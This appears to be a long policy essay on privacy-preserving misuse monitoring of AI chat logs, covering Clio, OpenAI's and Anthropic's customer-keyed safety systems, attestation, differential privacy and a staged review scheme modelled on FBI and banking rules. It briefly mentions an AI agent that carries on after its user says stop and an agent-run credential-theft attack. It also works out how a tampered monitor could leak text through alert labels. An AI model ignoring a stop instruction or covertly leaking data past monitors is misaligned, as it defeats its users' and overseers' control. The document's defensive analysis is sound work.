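Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In the privacy tests, an automated auditor found almost no identifying information in the finished clusters. However, Claude did both the writing and the auditing, so it may overlook the same detail twice. The 94% also measures how well Clio estimates what a whole population talks about, not how well it can spot one dangerous person.

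Clio drops small clusters of conversations to keep individuals anonymous, so it would probably miss someone planning a shooting alone. Thirty accounts running one campaign, however, might form a cluster of their own. Clio found a network like that, whose accounts used similar prompts to write search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. To ban such a network, Anthropic has to trace the cluster back to its accounts, which are then no longer anonymous.

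Clio also revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were flagging harmless requests, such as job seekers asking for help with their own CVs. This may be its most valuable use for innocent users, because a company can correct such mistakes without opening anyone's history.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Clio describes users in general, so it doesn't help review a particular flagged user. OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that address this problem. These are meant for business customers who had zero data retention (ZDR) and objected to Anthropic's June 2026 rule that it would store their text for 30 days.

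OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. For a customer with ZDR, it works as follows:

1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check it on its own.
2. The prompt and response stay in storage that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's software reads related interactions together and looks for patterns, such as someone who keeps probing the safeguards or an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.
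4. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records, and may show OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI also planned a version for customers who don't want to run their own storage, in which OpenAI would hold the text, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

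OpenAI uses Private Retention for some customers it declares ineligible for ZDR. It is a less private variant of the same system, which OpenAI used to call Eyes Off. OpenAI stores the encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and they may include flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. The sample presumably helps the software find misuse that the classifiers missed, but it also means storing messages that nobody has reason to suspect. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's healthcare agreement may use this variant for patient records.

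Staff may read these logs when the law requires it. That exception would make little sense if nobody could decrypt them, so the barrier to human reading seems to be at least partly a rule OpenAI sets for itself. OpenAI has since published the technical white paper it promised in August, and refers customers to an appendix on this variant.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system, which entered public beta in November, is similar but gives the customer a larger part in the investigation. The customer stores its prompts and responses, for example in Amazon or Google storage, encrypts them with its own keys and sets the access rules. Anthropic's software analyses what Anthropic calls a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. It sends any flag straight to the customer, whose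 staff investigate.

The flag is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. According to Pogorelec, security teams can load these cases into the software they already use to track other threats. As an example of what the system is meant to catch, Pogorelec cites an attack on about 50 organisations, which Anthropic reported in September. In that attack, one AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

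Anthropic has not made clear how far back a review can go. In August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the AI course company DeepLearning.AI, reported that customers would still have to keep the data for 30 days. Anthropic's September announcement gave no figure, as Help Net Security noted in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

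During the beta, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the text, and Anthropic doesn't use it to train models or classifiers. This protects customers, but it also means Anthropic can't use a wrong flag to improve the classifier unless the customer chooses to report it. Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves on the versions of Claude they operate, so their customers have to put more trust in the cloud provider than in Anthropic.

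Anthropic claimed that the system offers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", as quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. That's roughly true of privacy from Anthropic's staff. But under ordinary zero data retention, a bank could choose to keep no record of its employees' conversations with Claude, whereas this system requires it to keep one. An employee who has asked Claude about a medical problem may be worse off if their employer holds the log than if Anthropic does.

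### What the keys can and can't do

Software can't find a pattern in text that it can't decrypt, so customer-controlled keys usually still let the AI company's software unlock the data. The instructions for OpenAI's ordinary key-management product, for example, have the customer create a master key in its own cloud account and give OpenAI limited permission to use it. OpenAI never holds the key itself, but its software can send requests to the customer's account to unlock data.

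The customer can log every use of the key and withdraw permission at any time. The log records when the software unlocked something, but not what it did with the text afterwards. As DeepLearning.AI put it, promising that employees can't see the data is different from promising that the company's systems can't.

### Proving which program read the text

Confidential computing is the main way to close this gap. It relies on chips with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory stays encrypted even from the people who run the server. A check on stored conversations could work like this:

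1. The server loads a program into the protected area.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip has.
3. The customer's system compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
4. If it matches, the customer's system releases the decryption key to that protected area and nowhere else.
5. The program reads the text, sends out its result and erases the rest.

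Engineers call the signed fingerprint an attestation. Anthropic worked with the security firm Pattern Labs on a report about using these tools to run AI models, both to keep user data private and to prevent theft of the models. The risk of theft would give Anthropic a reason to develop the technology even if no customer asked for it.

Meta already uses a system built on AMD and Nvidia chips for AI features in WhatsApp. The system uses remote attestation to set up encrypted connections, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026). In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta also promised to publish parts of the system and pay outsiders who find flaws in it.

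Google has gone further towards a Clio that outsiders could check. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), which summarises Google's research, a language model inside the protected area sorts encrypted data from the Recorder app on Pixel phones into categories. Google publishes all the server code in a log that it can't secretly alter. The system releases only counts, with random noise that makes them differentially private. Formally, for any two sets of users that differ by one person, and any possible output S,

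P(output in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without the person),

sometimes with a small extra allowance. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about one person from the output. With ε = 1, the noise on a simple count is typically about 1. If a campaign used thirty accounts, the count for its category might rise from 0 to about 30, which would be easy to see. One person planning an attack would raise it from 0 to 1, which the noise would hide. This is a good way to find out whether a type of misuse is growing, but it can't identify whom to investigate, because its purpose is to make that impossible.

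### What can outsiders check?

An attestation shows which program ran, but someone still has to read the program to know whether it is harmless. AI companies will not publish their classifiers in full, because attackers would study them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the classifier secret and publish the smaller program around it that limits what can leave the protected area.

If each alert gives one of 20 categories and one of 5 severity levels, there are 100 possible alerts, and each carries at most about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). A page of English contains perhaps 3,000 bits once compressed. One alert can't carry a conversation, but a tampered program that sent an alert with every request could leak a page in about 450 requests. An auditor would want to check how often the program may send alerts as well as what they can contain.

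| Claim | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| The text sits in the customer's storage | The customer can look, and pays the storage bill |
| Only approved software reads it | The key log shows that something used the key; attestation is needed to show what |
| Only a label reaches the AI company | Attestation plus published code for whatever sends the label |
| The AI company's staff can't read it | An outside audit of the system and its exceptions |
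| The flags are usually right | The customer can compare each alert with the text |

In August, DeepLearning.AI noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design. Such an audit need not be huge. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, a comparable system for running AI models, with ten consultants and 100 person-days of work. But the review excluded the phone apps that use the system and the AMD-based confidential computing platform. That platform keeps Google's own staff out, so the review did not test an important part of the privacy claim.

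The table's last row shows an advantage over ordinary monitoring. Customers of these systems will have both the flags and the conversations, so they will be able to calculate how often the companies' flags are wrong. Outsiders have never been able to do this because none of them had both. If a few dozen banks counted their false alarms and published the total, that would give a better estimate of precision on business accounts than either company has released.

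### When the label is wrong

Suppose a law firm uses a model to prepare the defence of an accused hacker. The monitoring software detects weeks of questions about malware and stolen passwords and sends OpenAI an alert for serious cyber misuse. OpenAI's staff would normally resolve this by reading a few pages, but they can't see any. The firm could appeal by sharing the text, but it is privileged and the client may not agree, so the firm would have to choose between protecting its client's confidentiality and keeping its account.

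Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy* that these methods can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates matter because each new version of the program has a new fingerprint. If customers approve new versions automatically, the company can change the rules almost as easily as it can edit a policy page.

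Anthropic's approach suits the law firm somewhat better, because the flag goes to the firm's own staff, who may read the file. Anthropic gives up some control, and the firm takes on the work. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, said of OpenAI's design that zero data retention (ZDR) shifts the burden of investigation without removing it.

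That burden could be heavy. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of a bank's 20,000 employees each month, the security team would have 240 false alarms a year to review. If one employee a year really misused the model, that would be about 240 harmless cases for each real one, and people who find so few real cases tend to stop reading carefully.

### When the customer is the problem

A bank has good reasons to catch an outsider using its stolen credentials, but much weaker reasons to investigate its best trader and none to report itself. An alert would also tip off an attacker's front company, much as OpenAI's written notice before Safety Retention would. Both designs depend on the customer being the victim or the employer of whoever is misusing the model.

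OpenAI has some protection against dishonest customers, because it sees the category and severity of each alert and can close the account without the customer's cooperation. In its announcement, Anthropic leaves the investigation to the customer's staff and does not explain what happens if they do nothing. Anthropic may still learn that something is wrong, since it keeps the results of its ordinary safety classifiers even under zero data retention (ZDR).

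Storing each customer's text separately also makes it harder to link accounts. An attacker who splits a project between two companies' accounts might look harmless in each, and software could match the halves only if it could unlock both archives. The same separation protects innocent companies from being wrongly linked.

### Who is left out

Neither system covers personal accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that ChatGPT's personal plans keep their existing data settings. The new protection therefore doesn't cover the people with the longest stored histories.

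WhatsApp shows that confidential computing can work in an app for the general public, so the main obstacle is probably investigating the flags. When the customer is a bank, its security team can investigate a flagged employee. On a personal account, the customer is usually the suspect, so alerting the customer would warn the suspect. Someone else has to judge the flag, and at present that means the AI company's reviewers.

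OpenAI's staff can review suspected child abuse images even when they come from business customers with the strictest settings. If a hospital uploads clinical photographs of children, an OpenAI employee could therefore see a photograph of one of its patients.

### Does it count if only a machine looks?

Some people argue that a program can't invade anyone's privacy because it doesn't gossip or think less of anyone. This argument is fairly persuasive for software that compares files with a list of known images. It is less persuasive for a language model that can read a year of someone's chats and infer that their marriage is failing, particularly if they can lose their account or job because of its assessment.

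The EU's Court of Justice treats storage as an intrusion even if nobody looks at the data, and requires a separate justification for software that screens everyone's data. Under its approach, moving the archive to the customer's servers would change who has to justify storing it, but the storage would still be an intrusion. The European Court of Human Rights, which sees surveillance as a series of increasingly serious stages, would probably place a software-only search well below a human reading. A software search is therefore easier to defend, and because it is available, a reviewer who opens a year of chats straight away has to explain why a less intrusive method would not have worked.

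Removing every human reader can also leave automated flags unchecked. The EU court requires a person to re-examine each automated hit before the authorities take any measure against someone. Anthropic's design can meet a similar standard if the customer's staff read the conversation before they act. Under OpenAI's design, the company could suspend a hospital's access based on a category and a severity score, without approval from anyone who had read the conversation.

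Software also removes an unwritten limit on reviews, which is the time staff need to read conversations. In the invented example of 100,000 flagged accounts, reading every history would mean reviewing about 15 million conversations. At two minutes each, that would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. This workload has probably restrained companies more than any published rule. A program could do the same work in a few days, and could then search the histories of the 99.9 million users whom nobody had flagged.

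## What limits on reach and breadth would be proportionate?

Once software can read every user's history, staff time no longer limits how much a company can review, so written rules have to. AI companies publish few such rules, but intelligence agencies, banks and social media platforms have long had to decide when to look into someone's records. Some of their rules would suit flagged accounts, and AI companies can also learn from their mistakes.

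### Rules from other fields

The strictest limits come from the *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), known as the Necessary and Proportionate principles. More than 400 organisations have signed them, according to EFF's *Necessary and Proportionate* (2025). Under the principles, a state that wants to read someone's communications in a criminal case must show an independent judge that a serious crime is highly probable, that the records would contain evidence of it, and that less invasive methods have failed. It may open only what is relevant to that crime, and must promptly destroy or return the rest.

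The principles set out duties for states, not companies, and a company could not copy the first condition, which requires a high probability of crime before any review. In the invented example, only about 15% of the accounts belonged to guilty users even after a first look, so a reviewer held to that condition would never start. It makes more sense to require stronger evidence as the reviewer asks to see more.

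The FBI's rules for searching Section 702 messages set a lower standard. An agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and choose terms that won't bring up much else. According to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the FBI needed several attempts to get agents to give real reasons for their searches. From 2019 agents could pick a reason from a menu, but the supervising court doubted that this counted as a statement of facts. In 2021 the FBI made them write the reason in their own words. Some then found ways to see the results without writing anything, so since September 2023 agents have had to give the reason before searching.

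The share of reviewed searches that failed the FBI's standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after April 2024. The FBI changed so much else in those years that it is unclear how much of the fall came from written reasons. The inspector general also relied on the Justice Department's lawyers to judge each search. Of the 68 remaining failures among 9,089 searches about Americans, 37 were typing mistakes and only 18 lacked enough facts.

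American banks must report customers whose transactions look criminal. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for bank examiners, describes how staff investigate an alert and then typically pass their findings to a separate person or committee, who decides whether to report. A bank normally has 30 days to file from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when software flags it. In urgent cases the bank must also telephone the authorities at once. Under the manual, examiners should judge the bank's process and not criticise it over a single missed report unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Similar protection might help reviewers at AI companies, who otherwise have a strong incentive to keep reading in case they miss an attacker.

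Banks are not allowed to tell customers about a report, but campaigners for online users want the people affected to be told. The Santa Clara Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies* explains standards from 2018 under which platforms should publish figures on their enforcement, notify the people affected and offer a proper appeal. Apple, Google, Facebook and nine other services endorsed the standards, but very few followed through. A company that adopts limits voluntarily therefore needs to let someone outside check that it keeps to them.

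Two of the AI companies' own 2026 rules would also be useful. Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof access log, and OpenAI tells the parents of a teenager in acute distress only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI's rule would be a good one for referrals too.

### A staged scheme

A proportionate scheme would combine these parts, with each stage opening only enough to decide whether the next is justified.

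| Stage | What a person may open | How far back | Written reason | Who approves | What the company deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look | The messages that caused the flag and the conversation around them | No further | The suspected harm, then one line on the outcome | Nobody, since the flag is enough | If the reviewer clears the user, any copy kept only because of the flag |
| Targeted search | Passages that software finds in answer to a specific question | The window for that harm | The facts from the first look, the question, and what would close the case | A second reviewer | The passages, 30 days after the case closes |
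| Full reading | Whole conversations, newest first | The same window, or longer if a passage points to something older | Why the passages raise a suspicion they can't settle | An outside approver | The same, and any notes on unrelated matters at once |
| Another account | The material that matches the flagged account, then a targeted search | The same window | Facts about that account, not just the first one | An outside approver | Everything from a wrongly linked account, at once |

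If the company bans or refers the user, it would keep the relevant conversations for up to two years for use in appeals and court cases. After every review, it would keep a short record of the type of harm, the stages reached, the reasons and the result, without the user's text. The user's own saved chats would stay where they are.

The window would depend on the harm:

| Suspected harm | Targeted search | Full reading |
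|---|---|---|
| Spam or password sharing | None, though software may count similar messages over 7 days | None |
| Fraud or influence campaigns | 30 days | 30 days |
| Hacking | 90 days | 90 days, or 180 with outside approval |
| Planned violence or weapons of mass destruction | 180 days | 180 days, or a year with outside approval |

These numbers are judgements, because no company has published the evidence that would settle them. The Finnish school attacker prepared for nearly four months, so a 90-day window would have missed the beginning and a 180-day window would have covered all of it. Bank staff who look for suspicious patterns in cheques and money orders commonly review 30, 60 or 90 days. Spam does too little harm to justify a person reading anything old.

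Each window counts back from the flag, because a reviewer free to pick any 30 days would have the hindsight advantage that worried the Supreme Court in *Chatrie*. A second flag with the same cause would not open a new window. Otherwise, a security tester whose work triggers the classifier every week would always have a window open.

The windows should be maximums, so a reviewer who needs only a week of history should ask for only a week. In finance, people tend to start treating guidance as a requirement. American regulators suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time many people took this to mean that banks had to carry out a separate review of the customer. FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, clarified in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that no such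 duty exists. It also said that banks needn't record why they decided against a report, and that a short statement usually suffices if they do. Asking reviewers to write one line explaining why they cleared a user is therefore a small demand, and an auditor needs that record.

Some users need more protection. The FBI requires its deputy director to approve searches about politicians and journalists, and a lawyer to approve those about prominent religious figures. The deputy director who served for most of the period under review said he had refused several requests, some because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. For chats, if the first look shows that the user is a journalist, lawyer, doctor or priest, the outside approver should decide whether anyone may search that user's history.

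A reviewer may use what they find only if it concerns the harm they wrote down or reveals a separate threat to someone's life. If a search about a shooting turns up undeclared income, the reviewer should ignore it. A user who appeals should have more freedom than the company and could point to any conversation of any age, so a harmless explanation from three years ago would still count.

### Linked accounts and colleagues

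Software should establish that two accounts are linked before a person sees anything from the second one. The more accounts the software compares, the stronger the match has to be. Suppose it compares a flagged account with 100 million others, looking for an unusual passage of code that one innocent account in a million also contains. It would find about 100 innocent accounts. If it also required a matching payment card, and one innocent account in a million matched by chance, the expected number of innocent matches would fall to 0.0001. That assumes the two clues are independent, which isn't true for colleagues who share a company card and a code library.

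A shared employer, university or internet address would never justify opening a colleague's account. The reviewer would need evidence about that colleague, such as messages that continue the same attack. Where a business serves many people through one account, reviewers would open only the flagged person's messages. If the business doesn't label its users, the AI company should ask it to identify the flagged person's conversations, unless the business is itself the suspect.

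When FBI agents could search for many people at once with a single justification, one bad decision could lead to many improper searches. Between 2019 and 2021, Justice Department reviews found tens of thousands of improper searches that came from such batches. Since the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch in September 2023, reviewers have found two batches that failed the standard. To avoid the same problem, an AI company should require separate approval for each linked account, even when software finds thirty at once.

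### Three flagged accounts

A novelist asks for help with a chapter in which a gunman attacks a shopping centre, and a classifier flags the conversation for planned violence. A reviewer finds an invented town, a chapter number and a complaint about the pacing, writes "fiction, invented setting" and closes the case. Nobody sees the novelist's other chats, and the flag does not lead the company to keep the chapter for two years.

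The scheme matters more if she opens a new chat and asks only how quickly police would reach a real shopping centre near her home, because nothing in that conversation explains the question. A second reviewer approves a search of her history for the centre's name, weapons and signs of a story, and the software finds a passage in which she plans the chapter. If she plans her books in a notebook instead, the search finds nothing, and the second reviewer should refuse a full reading because the absence of an explanation is not evidence against her.

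An attacker could pretend to be writing a novel, so reviewers should not close a case because it is framed as fiction if it also involves a real target, a date or access to a weapon. This rule would still miss an attacker who describes only invented places. The scheme also would not have settled whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account, because limits on what reviewers may read can't resolve a disagreement over when to call the police.

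A biologist who studies vaccines asks how a dangerous virus enters human cells, and the classifier flags her, as it does most weeks. The Santa Clara Principles expect moderators to understand the language and context of what they judge, so the reviewer needs to know some biology. The reviewer recognises a textbook question and writes a clearance note for this topic, and nobody opens the accounts of the thirty other people in her laboratory. When the next flag comes, software checks whether the question falls under the note, and only a different kind of question goes to a person. The note lapses after 180 days, the maximum the FBI sets for its search approvals.

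The clearance note is also the scheme's weakest point. A trained biologist is one of the few people who could make a biological weapon, and a note saying that her questions are normal would make it easier for her to hide an attempt. The note should therefore cover a topic rather than a person, and it should never cover questions about making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. A biologist who works on those questions would do better to apply for vetted access, which OpenAI already offers, than to face a review every week.

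In a final example, an attacker splits a break-in across six accounts. One writes a tool to map a company's network, another builds a fake login page, and a third sorts stolen passwords. A classifier flags the third account. The first look shows other people's passwords and the company's name, and a search of the account's last 90 days finds code that the attacker reused. Software matches this code and a payment card to the other five accounts. The approver agrees to open the matching passages in each, and these show the rest of the plan.

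The scheme might fail if the classifier flagged the first account instead, because a tool for mapping a network looks like routine work. To reduce this risk, when software flags a pattern across several conversations, the first look should be allowed to cover all the messages in that pattern. The attacker could still keep each account's work routine enough to avoid a flag, or do half of the work with another company's model.

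Extending a review to linked accounts could also catch the wrong people. Six professional testers whom a business has hired to attack its own network would share code, a payment card and a target, as a criminal group might. The reviewer could ask them for proof of the contract before reading further, but that would warn real attackers. If passwords have already been stolen, the AI company may have to suspend the accounts first and apologise later if it was wrong.

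### Objections

**Reviewing in stages loses time in emergencies.** If a reviewer believes someone may soon be killed or seriously hurt, they should be able to open the whole window at once, explain why in one sentence, and have the outside approver check the decision within a day. The FBI's rules have a similar exception for threats to life. The Necessary and Proportionate principles allow approval afterwards when a life is in imminent danger, but not merely because evidence might disappear. Even this exception would have been too slow if a review had begun only with the Florida State gunman's last question.

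Delay is a greater danger in cases that are serious but not obviously urgent. FBI staff said some requests for the most sensitive searches had waited weeks or months. For suspected violence, an approver should have an hour to answer, after which the reviewer may go ahead and record that no answer came. Written rules can also make staff too cautious. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses were very worried that agents had stopped running searches they ought to run, though the inspector general did not establish why the number of searches had fallen.

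Publishing a review window does, to some extent, teach attackers to wait it out. Banks face a similar problem. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and because the figure is public, some criminals split their deposits to stay below it. Lawmakers kept the threshold public and made the splitting illegal. AI companies could also treat deliberate attempts to outlast a window as a reason for suspicion, but with the same caution banks use. FinCEN says that a deposit near the limit is not enough by itself to require a report, and a six-month gap between two chats is usually not an attempt to avoid review.

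Waiting would also slow an attacker down. One who left 181 days between steps could take only about two steps a year, and could still be caught if an outside approver extended the window. State-backed hackers may be patient enough to do this anyway, and the scheme would miss some of them. Avoiding that would require keeping everyone's history open to review indefinitely.

The FBI's record supports the objection that internal approval is not independent. FBI lawyers approve searches, but a court, Justice Department auditors and an inspector general also provide oversight. The inspector general credits both outside and internal oversight with exposing the earlier problems. The FBI's own audit office has had more than a dozen vacancies. Despite all these checks, the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns against warrantless searches, reports that Justice Department overseers learned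 in August 2024 of a filtering tool that let agents search for Americans without anyone counting or tracking the searches.

An AI company's second reviewer can catch typing mistakes and weak reasons, but shares the employer's fear of missing an attacker, so the scheme sends requests for full readings and linked accounts to an outside approver. The workload looks manageable. In the invented example, about 5,855 accounts remain after the first look. If a fifth of them needed a full reading, and each request took half an hour to judge, the approver would need about 590 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. The approver would see the written request and the matching passages, not the whole account. Several companies could pay for one panel and appoint its members for fixed terms, so that no single company could dismiss a strict approver.

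One objection is that any look back over undeleted chats is too much. The best version of this objection is that people save chats for their own use, and saving them doesn't invite the company to read them. The Necessary and Proportionate principles say that states should never require providers to keep data in advance, so a user might fairly wonder why a company should choose to do so.

The objection succeeds for spam, and the scheme lets nobody read old chats in those cases. It is less convincing for planned violence, because refusing to look back would also hurt innocent users whose earlier chats could clear them. But the companies have not yet published evidence to settle whether such reviews prevent enough harm to justify the intrusion. They could at least let users lock old conversations with a key that only the user holds. Some attackers would use the lock, so companies might reasonably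 refuse certain high-risk requests from accounts that had turned it on.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor would need these figures for each type of harm:

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Flags, and the share of cases closed at each stage | How many innocent people each stage exposes |
| Age of the oldest message that changed a decision | Whether the window is too long or too short |
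| Requests that approvers refused or narrowed | Whether approval is more than a formality |
| Emergency reviews, and the share that the approver later rejected | Whether staff use the exception to avoid the rules |
| Linked accounts opened, and the share that proved unrelated | Whether the evidence for links is good enough |
| Time from flag to decision | Whether the stages cause dangerous delays |
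| Log entries with no matching case | Whether staff are prying or using an uncounted tool |
| Cleared users who later proved dangerous | What the limits cost |

The FBI could not give its inspector general figures or examples of the sensitive requests that its deputy director had refused, because it did not track them. Without a record of refusals, nobody can tell whether an approver is careful or signs everything. Under the Necessary and Proportionate principles, states should publish how many requests were approved and how many were refused.

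A compliance rate is not enough, because a reviewer could follow every rule and still open thousands of histories without finding anything relevant. The US government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 98.9% of the FBI's searches about Americans complied with the rules, but it sensibly also reports how many returned any data. That percentage covers only searches that the FBI labelled and logged, so an auditor has to compare the case records with the raw access log.

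The auditor can check a sample of reviews rather than repeat them all. If 1% of reviews broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Full readings and linked accounts should make up a much larger share of the sample because they expose the most. The auditor would have to read some users' conversations, so the same deletion rules should apply to the auditor's copies.

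The windows should expire unless the figures justify them. Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years in 2024, which forced it to reconsider the law. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, and one pending bill would revive it with a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). But existing court orders let surveillance continue until 17 March 2027, Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). An AI company could give its windows the same two-year life but allow no such continuation. If it had not published the figures by then, its reviewers would lose access to anything older than the flagged conversation, except in an emergency.
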